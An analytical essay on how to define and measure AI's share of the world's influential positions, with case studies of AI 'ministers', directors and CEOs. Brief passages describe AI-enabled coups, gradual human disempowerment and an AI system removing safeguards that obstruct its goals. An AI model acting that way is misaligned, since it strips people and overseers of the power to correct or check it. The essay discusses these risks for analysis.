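# Whether AI will hold a large share of the world's most influential positions

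## What the question asks

This question is about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people will divide economic and political power. The world's most influential positions include head of government, chief executive, central banker and manager of a large investment fund. People hold nearly all of these positions today and make most of the decisions that go with them, with help from staff, advisers and computers. But AI systems can now carry out long pieces of work alone, and firms and public bodies have begun to hand decisions to them.

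The answer depends on what "hold" means, and it can mean at least three things. An AI system may occupy an office, with the title and the legal powers. It may make the decisions while a person keeps the office. Or it may control resources such as money, computing power or machines, with or without an office. A forecaster can expect AI to occupy almost no offices but make a large share of the decisions. Two forecasters who seem to disagree may therefore be using different meanings of "hold".

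### One company, three answers

A hypothetical insurance company has ten senior executives, all of them people, and $10 billion in investments. If we count offices, AI holds none of the company's top positions.

Four of the ten, the heads of pricing, claims, hiring and purchasing, work with an AI system that prepares every decision. They read a summary and sign. None of them has changed anything in the past year, and their departments no longer employ anyone who could do the analysis by hand. If positions are counted by who makes the decisions, AI holds four of the ten.

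The head of investments, by contrast, writes the rules on how much risk to take and which industries to avoid, and she rewrites them when she dislikes the results, so a human still holds that position. Within her rules, though, an AI system buys and sells without anyone's approval, and it manages $8 billion of the $10 billion. If we count the resources that move on an AI's order, the AI's share is 80 percent.

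Zero, 40 and 80 percent all correctly describe the same firm, but they are useful for different purposes. A court that wants to know who is accountable for a decision will look at the offices. A customer asking why her premium went up needs to know what made the decision. A regulator worried about a sudden mass sale of shares should look at the resources.

None of the three figures shows who gives the AI its instructions. If one shareholder owns the whole company and sets the goals of every AI system in it, AI makes many of the decisions, but that person rules through it. This differs from AI systems pursuing goals of their own, though public discussion often confuses the two. Surveys about AI and power may cover only the power that people gain from AI. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations,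 an American foreign policy institute, between April and June 2026. Nearly 70 percent of respondents expected the companies that build the most advanced AI to gain more political leverage from it than any other nonstate actor. That forecast is about companies and the people who run them, and doesn't address how much those companies will let their AI systems decide.

Of the three senses, AI deciding behind human office-holders already has the most everyday examples. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists credit, insurance pricing, hiring and content moderation among the decisions that algorithms influence, and treats AI there as part of the institution rather than a tool it uses. The degree of influence varies, however. A loan officer who regularly overrules credit scores is still in charge, but not when a score ends the application before any officer sees it.

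### The terms

An *influential position* is a role whose holder can regularly change outcomes for many people. A central banker who sets interest rates holds one, but a private citizen who wins a single lawsuit with wide effects does not, because her influence ends with the case. The total number of influential positions varies greatly depending on how much influence a role needs to count as one.

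The *AI share* is the fraction of influential positions that AI systems hold, either by number or weighted by influence. If AI systems held 5 of 100 influential positions, and those 5 carried a third of the total influence, the AI share would be 5 percent by number and about 33 percent weighted by influence.

*Formal holding* means having the title and legal powers of a position. *Effective holding* means making the decisions that belong to it, whoever has the title. In the invented insurer, the head of claims holds her post formally and the AI system holds it effectively, which makes her a *figurehead*. Figureheads existed long before AI, such as constitutional monarchs who sign laws that a parliament has written, but having software make a figurehead's decisions would be new.

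The two kinds of holding could diverge widely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization could fail, describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence. The paper rates effective human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is conceptual, and nobody has measured a society with it. It also doesn't specify how influence is spread among people, so a dictatorship and a democracy could in principle receive the same score. The paper considers disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence.

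An AI can do most of the work of a position without holding it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI. But human researchers remained in control of the process. By the definitions above, people still hold the research positions at Anthropic, both formally and effectively, even though AI contributes a large and growing part of the output.

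An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or messages. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent in this sense. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, gives ordinary examples of an agent's work: filling out online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar.

A *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, should act. A client is her lawyer's principal, and a family that sends an AI agent to negotiate the price of a house is that agent's principal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the house purchase and a more political case, in which AI agents speak for people in public deliberations and lawmaking that those people lack the capacity to follow themselves. The principal matters in law because somebody has to answer for harm. *Risks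 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may have no accountable principal. Somebody may have set it up to act on its own behalf, or it may still be running after the person it worked for has died.

*Delegation* means handing decisions to an agent while keeping, at least formally, the power to take them back. The insurer's head of investments delegates, because she can change the rules tomorrow and the trading will change too. The head of claims also believes she delegates, and she has the right to take her decisions back, but she has no staff left who could make them. Delegation can thus turn into effective holding by AI without anyone deciding that it should, which is why the definition includes the words "at least formally".

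### What AI agents can do in late 2026

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. The second figure is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks of about one working week and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

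These numbers come mostly from tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. The models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

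Figures from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of its researchers' tasks without help when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring the training of a model and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that people have to watch the results closely because work that looks complete can contain serious mistakes.

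How impressive this is depends on how reliable the agents must be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to calculate that, if agents must succeed four times out of five, they can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward correction for tasks that researchers had described badly or that had no solution.

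The stricter standard is probably closer to the right one for influential positions. Few boards would keep a chief executive whose work needed redoing half the time, and a chief executive or minister spends much of the job choosing which problem to take up, a choice nobody can check for years. AI agents in late 2026 can therefore do a good deal of the work around such a position but are weak at making the choices that give it influence. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so this weakness may not last over the ten or twenty years that a forecast might cover.

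Whether AI holds influential positions depends on how much autonomy organizations choose to grant it, as well as on its capabilities. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains two scenarios with the same level of technology, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. They differ in how much autonomy organizations give it. In one, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, and many new roles appear. In the other, firms push people out of the loop, and widespread job losses follow. The office declined to say how likely either is.

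### Why the share matters

The holders of influential positions decide how a state spends its budget, what the law permits, whom large employers hire, and when the police or the army may use force. People without such positions live with these decisions every day and have few ways to change them. If AI systems made most of these decisions, how well ordinary people live would depend on what those systems aim for and on who, if anyone, could correct them.

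Many positions also carry power over other positions. Boards appoint chief executives, presidents nominate judges and parliaments rewrite election laws, so today's holders have a say in who comes next. They can also loosen the limits on themselves. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on global problems, warns that people who seek power and already have authority might remove the safeguards others have put in place. An AI system with the same powers might do so too if the safeguards obstructed its goal. People may therefore find a share of positions much harder to win back than it was to give away.

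A single soldier doesn't hold an influential position by any ordinary count, but a government that wants to use its army against its own citizens needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how leaders could replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so that they no longer need human supporters. People would still officially hold every top position in such a state, so a count of those positions would miss that soldiers and staff had lost the power to check the government by refusing.

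There are two main competing answers. The first is that human influence will erode as AI systems take over one task after another because they are faster, cheaper or better. Researchers call the cumulative loss gradual disempowerment, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* stresses that each handover can look reasonable on its own. The second answer is that ownership and law will preserve human influence even if AI does most of the work, because people would own the companies, collect the profits, elect the governments and write the rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, contains elements of both. It says that AIs may come to control a large part of the economy, and it expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether such rights still work once the people who hold them no longer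 do the jobs, or understand the decisions, that the rights are meant to control.

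## Which positions are influential and how to count them

Measuring AI's share of influential positions requires a list of those positions. Social scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to make one, because no register of powerful people exists. The three main methods are to count people in high office, ask insiders who matters, or trace who got their way in actual decisions. Domhoff calls these "who sits," "who stands out" and "who wins" in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*. The methods can produce quite different lists, so AI could have a large share of one and none of another.

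### Counting offices

In *The Power Elite* (2000, first published in 1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills placed American power in the "command posts" at the top of the big corporations, the federal government and the military. He studied the social and economic ties between the people in these posts and concluded that they formed a single interlocking group. Mills knew that people in power often listen to celebrities and consultants, but he didn't count these advisers among those in command. He would probably have treated an AI adviser the same way.

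Thomas Dye, a political scientist, began counting such posts in 1972. He and his students listed the positions with authority over the main activities of large American institutions, including banks, universities and foundations. According to Reynolds's course text, also titled *The Power Elite*, they found that the holders of these posts controlled half of the country's industrial, communications, transportation and banking assets and two-thirds of its insurance assets. Fewer than 250 people held the most influential posts in the federal government. The figures are decades old, but they suggest that a forecaster could learn a lot from watching a fairly short list of posts.

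The usual method has no rule for where the elite ends, so researchers largely decide how short to make the list of positions. As Hoffmann-Lange (2018) explains in *Methods of Elite Identification*, they usually decide roughly how many people to include, choose the sectors, pick the most important organizations in each sector and then take the top posts. The number of people usually depends on the money and staff available, and has ranged from a few hundred to 5,000 or more.

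Researchers also have to choose between counting positions and counting their holders. A German study from 1995 started with 4,587 positions but ended up with 3,941 people, because some of them held several. That gap is modest, but AI could make it much larger, because a single model could fill thousands of positions at the same time and a count of holders would include it only once. The AI share, as defined earlier, counts positions.

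A count of formal offices misses anyone whose influence comes from connections, knowledge or skill at bargaining. It also includes people who never use the powers of their post. In 2026 such a count would show almost no AI, though the result could change if the researcher attributed a figurehead's post to the AI controlling that person.

### Asking who matters

For a study of Atlanta published in 1953, the sociologist Floyd Hunter interviewed professionals and people thought to be powerful about who had the most power in the city. He concluded that a fairly small number of corporate leaders ran it.

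Hunter then tried the same approach on the whole country. He asked influential national associations to name five top leaders each, leaving out elected and appointed officials, and got nearly 500 names. Between 1953 and 1958 he held several rounds of interviews in which people rated the influence of those named from 1 to 3. Between 100 and 200 men consistently ranked highest, and most of the leading 100 knew each other personally.

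Of those 100, 52 were politicians or political appointees, even though the list had initially excluded them. Hunter allowed them in the last two rounds and never made clear how he combined the results. Hoffmann-Lange also doubts that busy national leaders went through lists of several hundred names, and considers the findings unreliable.

Even a careful version of the study would have trouble at the national level, where hardly anyone knows who matters outside their own field. An expert on farm policy can't say much about who shapes bank regulation. Scott (2012) says researchers using this method study "images of power," which may differ from power itself. The Council on Foreign Relations survey discussed earlier has a similar limitation, because it records expectations.

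Asking people to nominate who is influential favors well-known names, and AI would make this bias worse. A famous chatbot would probably get many nominations, while a scoring system inside an insurance company would get none, because few outsiders have heard of it. But the method works better when researchers ask people about their own organization or about decisions they took part in. If asked whose judgment settles a claim, the staff of a claims department might well name the software.

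### Tracing decisions

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought researchers should look at who actually prevails. In the late 1950s he studied decisions in several policy areas in New Haven, Connecticut, using observation, official records, newspapers and interviews. He counted how often each person successfully proposed or vetoed something.

Dahl identified 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones in New Haven. Only three of the top 50 had succeeded in more than one area of policy, and 27 had influenced just one decision. Only 11 of the 50 belonged to the city's social or economic upper class. Dahl concluded that different people influenced different things and that no single group ran the city, a view political scientists call pluralism.

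Domhoff, who works in the tradition of Hunter and Mills, disputes Dahl's account of New Haven, citing interviews and archives that Domhoff examined later. He also points out that later researchers in Atlanta confirmed Hunter's results by studying both reputation and decisions, and that all three methods led to the same conclusion in Dallas. So part of the old disagreement may have arisen because the researchers studied different cities.

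The methods don't always agree. In Indonesia, researchers compared 815 people whose names often appeared together in national newspapers with a list of 1,178 office-holders. Only 22 percent of the office-holders were also on the newspaper list. Business and military figures made up more than twice as large a share of the newspaper list as of the office-holder list. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the unusual political role of Indonesia's military leaders. Still, AI's share of one list would be a poor guide to its share of the other.

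Of the three methods, tracing decisions comes closest to measuring effective holding, because it ignores titles. If an AI system's proposals regularly became policy and its objections regularly stopped projects, Dahl's method would count it among the leaders. But a country makes far more important decisions than a city, and nobody knows how to pick a few that represent the rest.

Hoffmann-Lange warns that researchers can also credit the wrong person when someone who seems to win is only representing someone else. AI agents are supposed to act for a principal, so this mistake would be easy to make with them. An agent that wins every negotiation over a city's building contracts may have no power of its own if the mayor tells it exactly what to ask for.

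### Power outside decisions

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl had looked only at issues that reached a decision. People also have power if they can keep an issue from coming up.

In New Haven, Mayor Richard Lee worked with a Citizens Action Commission that never vetoed his proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. But the commission may have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike, and the record of decisions would look the same either way.

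An AI system could have this kind of power without holding any office. For example, a city might receive 10,000 complaints a month and use AI to rank them, while its officials have time to read only the top 200. The officials make every decision, but they never see the other 9,800 complaints. Bachrach and Baratz would look for the system's power in those unread complaints, and would also ask whether officials had stopped drafting plans that they expected the AI to flag as too risky.

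Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went further in 1974, arguing that the powerful can also shape what other people want, so that no conflict arises. They may do this without intending to and without either side noticing. On this view, an AI system could have power without any goals of its own. If hundreds of millions of people asked the same few models whom to trust and how to vote, and their opinions drifted toward the models' answers, Lukes would probably count this as power, even if humans held every office and made every decision. That would not settle whether the power belonged to the models or to the companies that trained them.

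Lukes's kind of power is very hard to measure because a researcher would have to know what people would have wanted without it. For example, people who agree with a chatbot may have changed their minds because of it or may have agreed all along.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI adds a new kind of power, in which a system acts on its forecasts before anyone sees that there is a decision to make. Their examples include software that determines which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases go to the top of an investigator's queue. They usefully distinguish forecasts that only appear in a report, which have limited power, from those that automatically trigger alerts or actions. But they offer a framework for discussion and no measurements, and many of their examples look like a faster version of the agenda-setting that Bachrach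 and Baratz described.

A list of positions can cover some of this by including, for example, a chief of staff who decides what a president reads or the head of an office that sorts complaints. It can't cover influence over what people want, because that influence doesn't come with a position. AI could therefore have much more influence than its share of positions suggests.

### Lists of the world's powerful

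Most of this research covered one city or one country. *They're Global Citizens. They're Hugely Rich. And They Pull the Strings* (Rothkopf, 2008) estimated that the whole world had roughly 6,000 especially powerful people, or about one in every 1.1 million. To qualify, a person must be able to regularly influence millions of lives across international borders. The group includes heads of state, executives, investors, generals, religious leaders, and heads of terrorist and criminal organizations.

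Rothkopf's test resembles the definition of an influential position used here, except that it requires influence across national borders. The chief minister of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh governs more than 200 million people but might not qualify, because nearly all of them live in one country. The test also leaves a lot to judgment, so two people who applied it separately would probably come up with different names.

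Magazine rankings are much shorter. *Forbes* named 75 people in its 2018 ranking of the world's most powerful, or about one in every 100 million. Rothkopf's group is 80 times as large. A list as short as the *Forbes* one is of little use for tracking AI's share of influential positions, since replacing one person with an AI would change the share by more than a percentage point.

Two lists of similar length can also contain very different people. According to the blog post *Where do global elites study?*, Ricardo Salas-Diaz and Kevin Young collected the biographies of more than 6,000 members of the global elite to find out where they went to college. Their list included chief executives, board members, heads of state, central bankers and people from international organizations and think tanks. The post does not list generals, religious leaders or crime bosses, who all appear in Rothkopf's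 group.

Academic databases have clearer rules. For *Who Rules the World?*, Gerring, Oncel and colleagues (2019) collected data on 38,085 political leaders in 145 countries between 2010 and 2013. They covered presidents and prime ministers, cabinets, supreme courts, parliaments and some people with informal power. They warn against looking only at the person at the top. By that measure, India became female-dominated when Indira Gandhi became prime minister in 1966, and male-dominated again when she left. A count of AI heads of government would change just as abruptly.

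Nyrup and Bramwell's *WhoGov dataset* records who sat in the cabinet every July from 1966 to 2023. It covers 58,670 cabinet members in 177 countries and leaves out countries with 400,000 citizens or fewer. To track trends over time, a forecaster could continue the series and note each year whether any cabinet post had gone to an AI, but the series doesn't cover business.

Bühlmann, Christesen and colleagues (2025), in *Varieties of Economic Elites?*, fill part of that gap. Their World Elite Database covers 3,850 positions in 16 countries, which together produce 54 percent of the world's GDP. It includes three groups:

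- The chairs and chief executives of companies in each country's main stock index, and of other firms that are about as large.
- People on national rich lists whose fortunes exceed half the average market value of the three smallest companies in that index.
- People who shape the rules of the economy, such as economic ministers, central bank governors, lobbyists, union leaders and top corporate lawyers.

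The size cutoffs for companies and fortunes are precise enough for others to apply. The choice of rule-makers is less precise, because a team of experts in each country decides which of these roles matter there. The rich lists also fit poorly in a count of positions, because a fortune is not a role. How well wealth measures power is a separate question.

### Why weights matter

About 82 percent of the people on the list that Gerring and colleagues compiled, or 31,269, sit in a lower house or in a parliament's only chamber. Only 210 belong to the top group, which consists of the one or two most powerful people in each country. If AI held only those 210 posts, its share of the list would be about 0.6 percent, whereas holding only those parliamentary seats would give it a share of about 82 percent, even though people still ran every government.

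A group's share of positions can also vary a lot by rank. Averaged across countries, women made up 19 percent of all the leaders in the data but only 8 percent of those at the very top. AI's share might also be smaller at the top if organizations hand over lower-ranking posts first.

Suppose there are 1,000 influential positions. Nine hundred are lesser posts with a weight of 1 each, and 100 are top posts with a weight of 50 each, for a total weight of 5,900. If AI holds 300 of the lesser posts, it has 30 percent of the positions but only about 5 percent of the influence (300/5,900). Holding 10 of the top posts instead would give it 1 percent of the positions but more than 8 percent of the influence (500/5,900).

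The result depends heavily on the weight of a top post:

| What AI holds | Share by number | Top post weighs 10 | Top post weighs 50 | Top post weighs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lesser posts | 30% | 15.8% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 10 top posts | 1% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 9.6% |

If each of the 10 top posts has a weight of 10 and each of the 300 lesser posts has a weight of 1, the lesser posts together count three times as much as the top ones. If each top post instead has a weight of 200, the lesser posts together count about a seventh as much. Two forecasters who choose different weights could therefore agree on which posts AI will hold and still disagree about whether its share of influence is large.

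Leaving out weights is also a choice, because it gives every post the same weight. The World Elite Database has 569 positions for Britain and 264 for the United States, so a plain total would count Britain more than twice as heavily, although the US economy is several times larger. Gerring and colleagues calculate an average for each country first, so that China and other countries with large elites don't dominate, but this gives the smallest country as much weight as the largest.

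Positions are hard to weight accurately by influence. Hoffmann-Lange says researchers can determine the weights only by studying who influences whom in actual decisions, which is slow and expensive. Budgets and staff numbers are easier to get but can mislead. A central bank may employ fewer people than a large hospital, but its governor affects the cost of nearly every loan in the country.

### When votes are not power

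Weighting board members or shareholders by their number of votes can misstate their power, even though the weights look exact. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, showed why in the 1960s. The index named after him instead measures how often a voter's switch would change the result.

Take a company with three shareholders. Anna has 49 votes, Ben has 49 and an AI system has 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Four combinations of supporters are enough to pass it:

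- Anna and Ben, with 98 votes. If either switches, the proposal fails.
- Anna and the AI, with 51 votes. If either switches, the proposal fails.
- Ben and the AI, with 51 votes. If either switches, the proposal fails.
- All three, with 100 votes. If any one of them switches, the other two still have enough.

That makes six cases in which a switch changes the result, and each shareholder accounts for two of them. Each shareholder, including the AI with 2 percent of the votes, therefore has a third of the power.

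A small change in the votes can reverse this. If Anna has 51 votes, Ben 47 and the AI 2, Anna wins every time and the other two have no power. The AI would still have none if it had 47 votes and Ben had 2.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real voters have allies. Suppose again that Anna and Ben have 49 votes each and the AI system has 2, but that Ben now lets the AI decide his votes. The AI then controls 51 votes and Anna can never win or block anything, although a list of shareholders would still show the AI with 2 percent.

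### What a usable definition must fix

To forecast what share of the most influential positions AI will hold, a forecaster needs a list of positions that other people could reproduce. "The chief executives of the 500 largest companies by revenue, and the heads of government, finance ministers and central bank governors of the 50 largest economies" would work because, unlike with "the world's most powerful people", anyone can look up who belongs on the list. The forecaster also has to define a large share, since some people would call 10 percent large and others would set the threshold at half.

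The weights have to be public before the count. Otherwise the forecaster can choose weights that make the forecast come true, and the table above shows how much that choice can change the result. Publishing the unweighted share also helps, because readers can check it without accepting anyone's view of how much each position matters.

AI's measured share of influential positions depends on both the date of the count and the date of the list. A list drawn up in 2026 may include posts that have become ceremonial by 2046. But switching to a new list in 2046 could change the share even if AI had taken over no posts. Bühlmann and colleagues plan to update their database every two years, which would at least show when the posts had changed.

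New kinds of position may cause the most trouble for counting. Suppose that people hold all 1,000 influential positions today, and that over the next 20 years another 1,000 equally influential ones appear, all held by AI. The new positions might involve dividing computing power among thousands of AI agents or settling disputes between them. AI's share of all influential positions would then have risen from zero to 50 percent without any person losing a post, but its share of the positions on the 2026 list would still be zero.

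The share of the old list shows whether AI has replaced people in the posts they used to hold, and the share of the updated list shows how much of the world's influence people still have. If a forecaster gives only the first figure, people could appear to have kept all their power even though most important decisions had moved to posts that weren't on the old list.

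## When an AI counts as holding a position

A few governments and companies have already given AI systems titles such as minister, director and chief executive, though most of those systems decide very little. Other AI systems have no title but make decisions that a human only signs. To measure AI's share of positions, a forecaster needs a rule for deciding which of these systems hold one.

### From adviser to office-holder

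An AI system can have one of four roles in a position:

| Role of the AI | Who has the title | Who makes the decisions | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A human | The human | Weighs the AI's advice against other sources |
| Default decision-maker | A human | The AI, unless the human objects | Reviews finished proposals and changes some |
| Decision-maker with a figurehead | A human | The AI | Signs, with no realistic way to do otherwise |
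| Office-holder | The AI | Usually the AI | Nothing, or supervises from outside |

In a central bank, an AI adviser would forecast inflation under several interest rates, and the governor would choose among them. An AI that was the default decision-maker would propose a single rate, which the governor would sign unless she saw a problem. She would become a figurehead, like the insurer's head of claims, if she kept signing after the bank had let go of every economist who could work out a different rate. If the law named the AI as governor, its rate would take effect without her signature.

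An AI starts to effectively hold a governor's post when the governor goes from reviewing its proposals to being a figurehead. The paperwork is the same in both cases, an AI proposal with a human signature, so a forecaster has to say how to treat each. If 100 of 1,000 posts have figureheads and people sign an AI's proposals by default in another 300, a strict count of only the figurehead posts gives AI 10 percent. A looser count that adds half a post for each default case gives it 25 percent.

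Formal office doesn't always give an AI more power than the other roles do, since an AI with a minister's title could be a figurehead for the people who write its instructions.

### Three tests

A researcher can start placing a real case on the scale by asking whose change of mind would change the outcome. The first test is whether interest rates would fall if the governor came to prefer lower ones. The second is whether rates would follow the AI's proposal if it changed while the governor's own views stayed the same. The AI effectively holds the position if only its change would make a difference, and the two share it to some degree if either change would.

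An adviser stays only as long as the person it advises wants it, so a researcher can also ask whether the person supposedly using an AI can dismiss it. An AI can hold a position even if someone can remove it, just as chief executives hold their posts although boards can dismiss them. Suppose only the prime minister can remove a ministry's AI system, and he would also remove a minister who kept overruling it. The minister then isn't the system's boss, but her power may have gone to the prime minister rather than to the AI. The right to dismiss an AI also gives little control if every available replacement is a copy of the same model.

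Finally, the human must be able to overrule the AI in practice. She needs time to examine a proposal, enough knowledge to find its faults, and staff who can prepare an alternative. She also needs to be able to overrule it wrongly without losing her job. An official who wrongly overrules the system may be fired, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the software, so a sensible official will rarely object, even when she has the time.

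### The minister who signs 98 percent

A hypothetical transport minister receives 1,000 proposals a year from an AI system, signs 980 and rejects 20. This 98 percent approval rate is not enough to conclude that the AI runs the ministry, because a minister who carefully reviews every proposal could have the same rate as one who signs nearly all of them unread.

One minister spent her first months correcting the system's drafts until they followed her priorities. She signs nearly everything because the system now proposes what she wants. If she decided to favor railways over roads, next month's proposals would favor railways, so she still holds the post. The other minister signs the day's pile before going home, and the 20 proposals she rejected were all missing an attachment. She would keep signing if the system itself began to favor railways.

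An auditor could test whether a minister uses her own judgment or approves whatever the system recommends. He would secretly replace 50 of the system's recommendations with their opposites, and cancel these proposals afterwards. A minister who signs 49 of them is probably approving whatever she is given, while one who signs only five is using her own judgment.

The size of the rejected proposals also matters. If the ministry spends $10 billion a year and the 20 rejected projects were worth $6 billion, the minister overruled the AI on most of the money. The 980 projects she approved would average about $4 million each.

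Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that a human is in charge. A minister might reject 400 of an AI's 1,000 proposals, then sign 390 of those after the AI rewords and resubmits them. She would have objected to 40 percent of the proposals but eventually approved 99 percent.

If it takes three hours to check one of an AI system's proposals properly, checking 1,000 takes 3,000 hours. A minister who works 50 hours a week for 46 weeks has 2,300 hours, and she has other duties. She could manage with a few analysts. If the ministry later cuts those analysts because the system does their work, she can go from being in charge to being a figurehead while still signing the same share of proposals.

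### Albania's minister without decisions

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, and promised that this would make them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details about how people would supervise the system. If the government had carried out the plan, an AI would have had a great deal of power, because it would have decided which companies build Albania's roads and supply its hospitals.

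A year later it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to an EFE report in ABC Color. Diella also has no staff, building or budget of its own.

Diella's actual work was much more modest. Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, an Albanian version of a New York Times report, describes a system that helps citizens apply for government services online and would soon also summarize bids to help assess which company was best qualified. That would make it an adviser, and possibly a default decision-maker if officials came to accept its assessments without reading the bids.

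The Albanian government has since lowered its claims. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* announces a new procurement model in which technology supports every step but people keep making the decisions. Rama said at the presentation that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for particular parts of the process. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand, contrary to the original plan. In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister still spoke of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

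Rama's government can change or remove Diella at any time. AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, answers directly to Rama, and Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reports that he also kept political responsibility for the system. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director and others of rigging tenders for a criminal group. EFE found no sign that anyone had used Diella for this. But if Diella did award contracts, officials with access to the system might be able to steer them, and those officials would then be making the decisions rather than the AI.

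Diella's legal position is weak too. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment, and their party argued that only real people may hold government office because an algorithm can't answer to citizens. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that the case involved no specific constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. It added that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers.

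The decrees remain in force, but they gave Diella no ministerial powers. It does not hold the post formally or in practice, although counting ministers by title alone would put one AI in Albania's cabinet.

### Kazakhstan's AI director

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and its companies include the national oil and gas firms and the power grid operator. Most lists of the country's influential positions would include a seat on its board. In October 2025 the fund gave a board seat to SKAI, an AI system based on a Kazakh language model, as an independent voting member.

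In January 2026, the fund's head of digitalization, Ablaikhan Ospanov, said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each, which comes to 18 to 42 decisions (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). It wrote an opinion on every item and then voted, nearly always in favor, as the other directors did.

We can learn as little about an AI's influence from these votes as from the minister's signatures. When a whole board votes yes, removing any one director's vote doesn't change the result. SKAI could still have had influence if its opinions persuaded other directors, or if managers dropped plans that they expected it to oppose, but a record of votes would show neither. The documented facts support calling it an adviser that also casts a vote.

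Even the vote is legally doubtful. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply, which ТАСС's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes. The regulator wrote that only a human being can sit on the board of a joint-stock company, including a state-owned one, and that an independent director must have professional judgment and personal responsibility. If the regulator is right, SKAI never legally became a director, even though the fund had listed it among its top managers and notified the stock exchange.

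SKAI's independence is also questionable. The system runs on closed servers, but the underlying model belongs to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, so the state owns both the fund and the model that votes on its board.

The fund wants to use AI much more widely, and its chief executive said that 70 percent of management decisions would involve AI within two years, according to Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ*. But a decision "involves" AI whether a manager glances at a machine-written summary or the AI makes the choice alone, so the fund could reach its target without AI taking over any positions.

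### VITAL and the AI chief executives

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that VITAL, a program that analyzed biotechnology companies, had joined its board. Hong Kong law didn't recognize VITAL as a director, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described it as a board member with observer status. But he said the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported it.

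That agreement let VITAL veto an investment but not force the directors to make one, and they could abandon the agreement at any time. VITAL was far less capable than the systems of 2026, but it probably came closer to sharing a position than Diella has, because its users had made a real decision depend on its output.

AI chief executives have had less to decide. In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, made an AI character called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company assigned it to speed up routine work, analyze data for daily decisions and help manage risk. Software can do all of these tasks without running a company.

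Dictador, a rum producer, also named an AI-powered robot, Mika, as its chief executive in 2022. Mika helped find potential customers and choose artists to design bottles. A Dictador executive told Reuters in 2023 that people still made the company's major decisions, so Mika was an adviser that also made some minor decisions.

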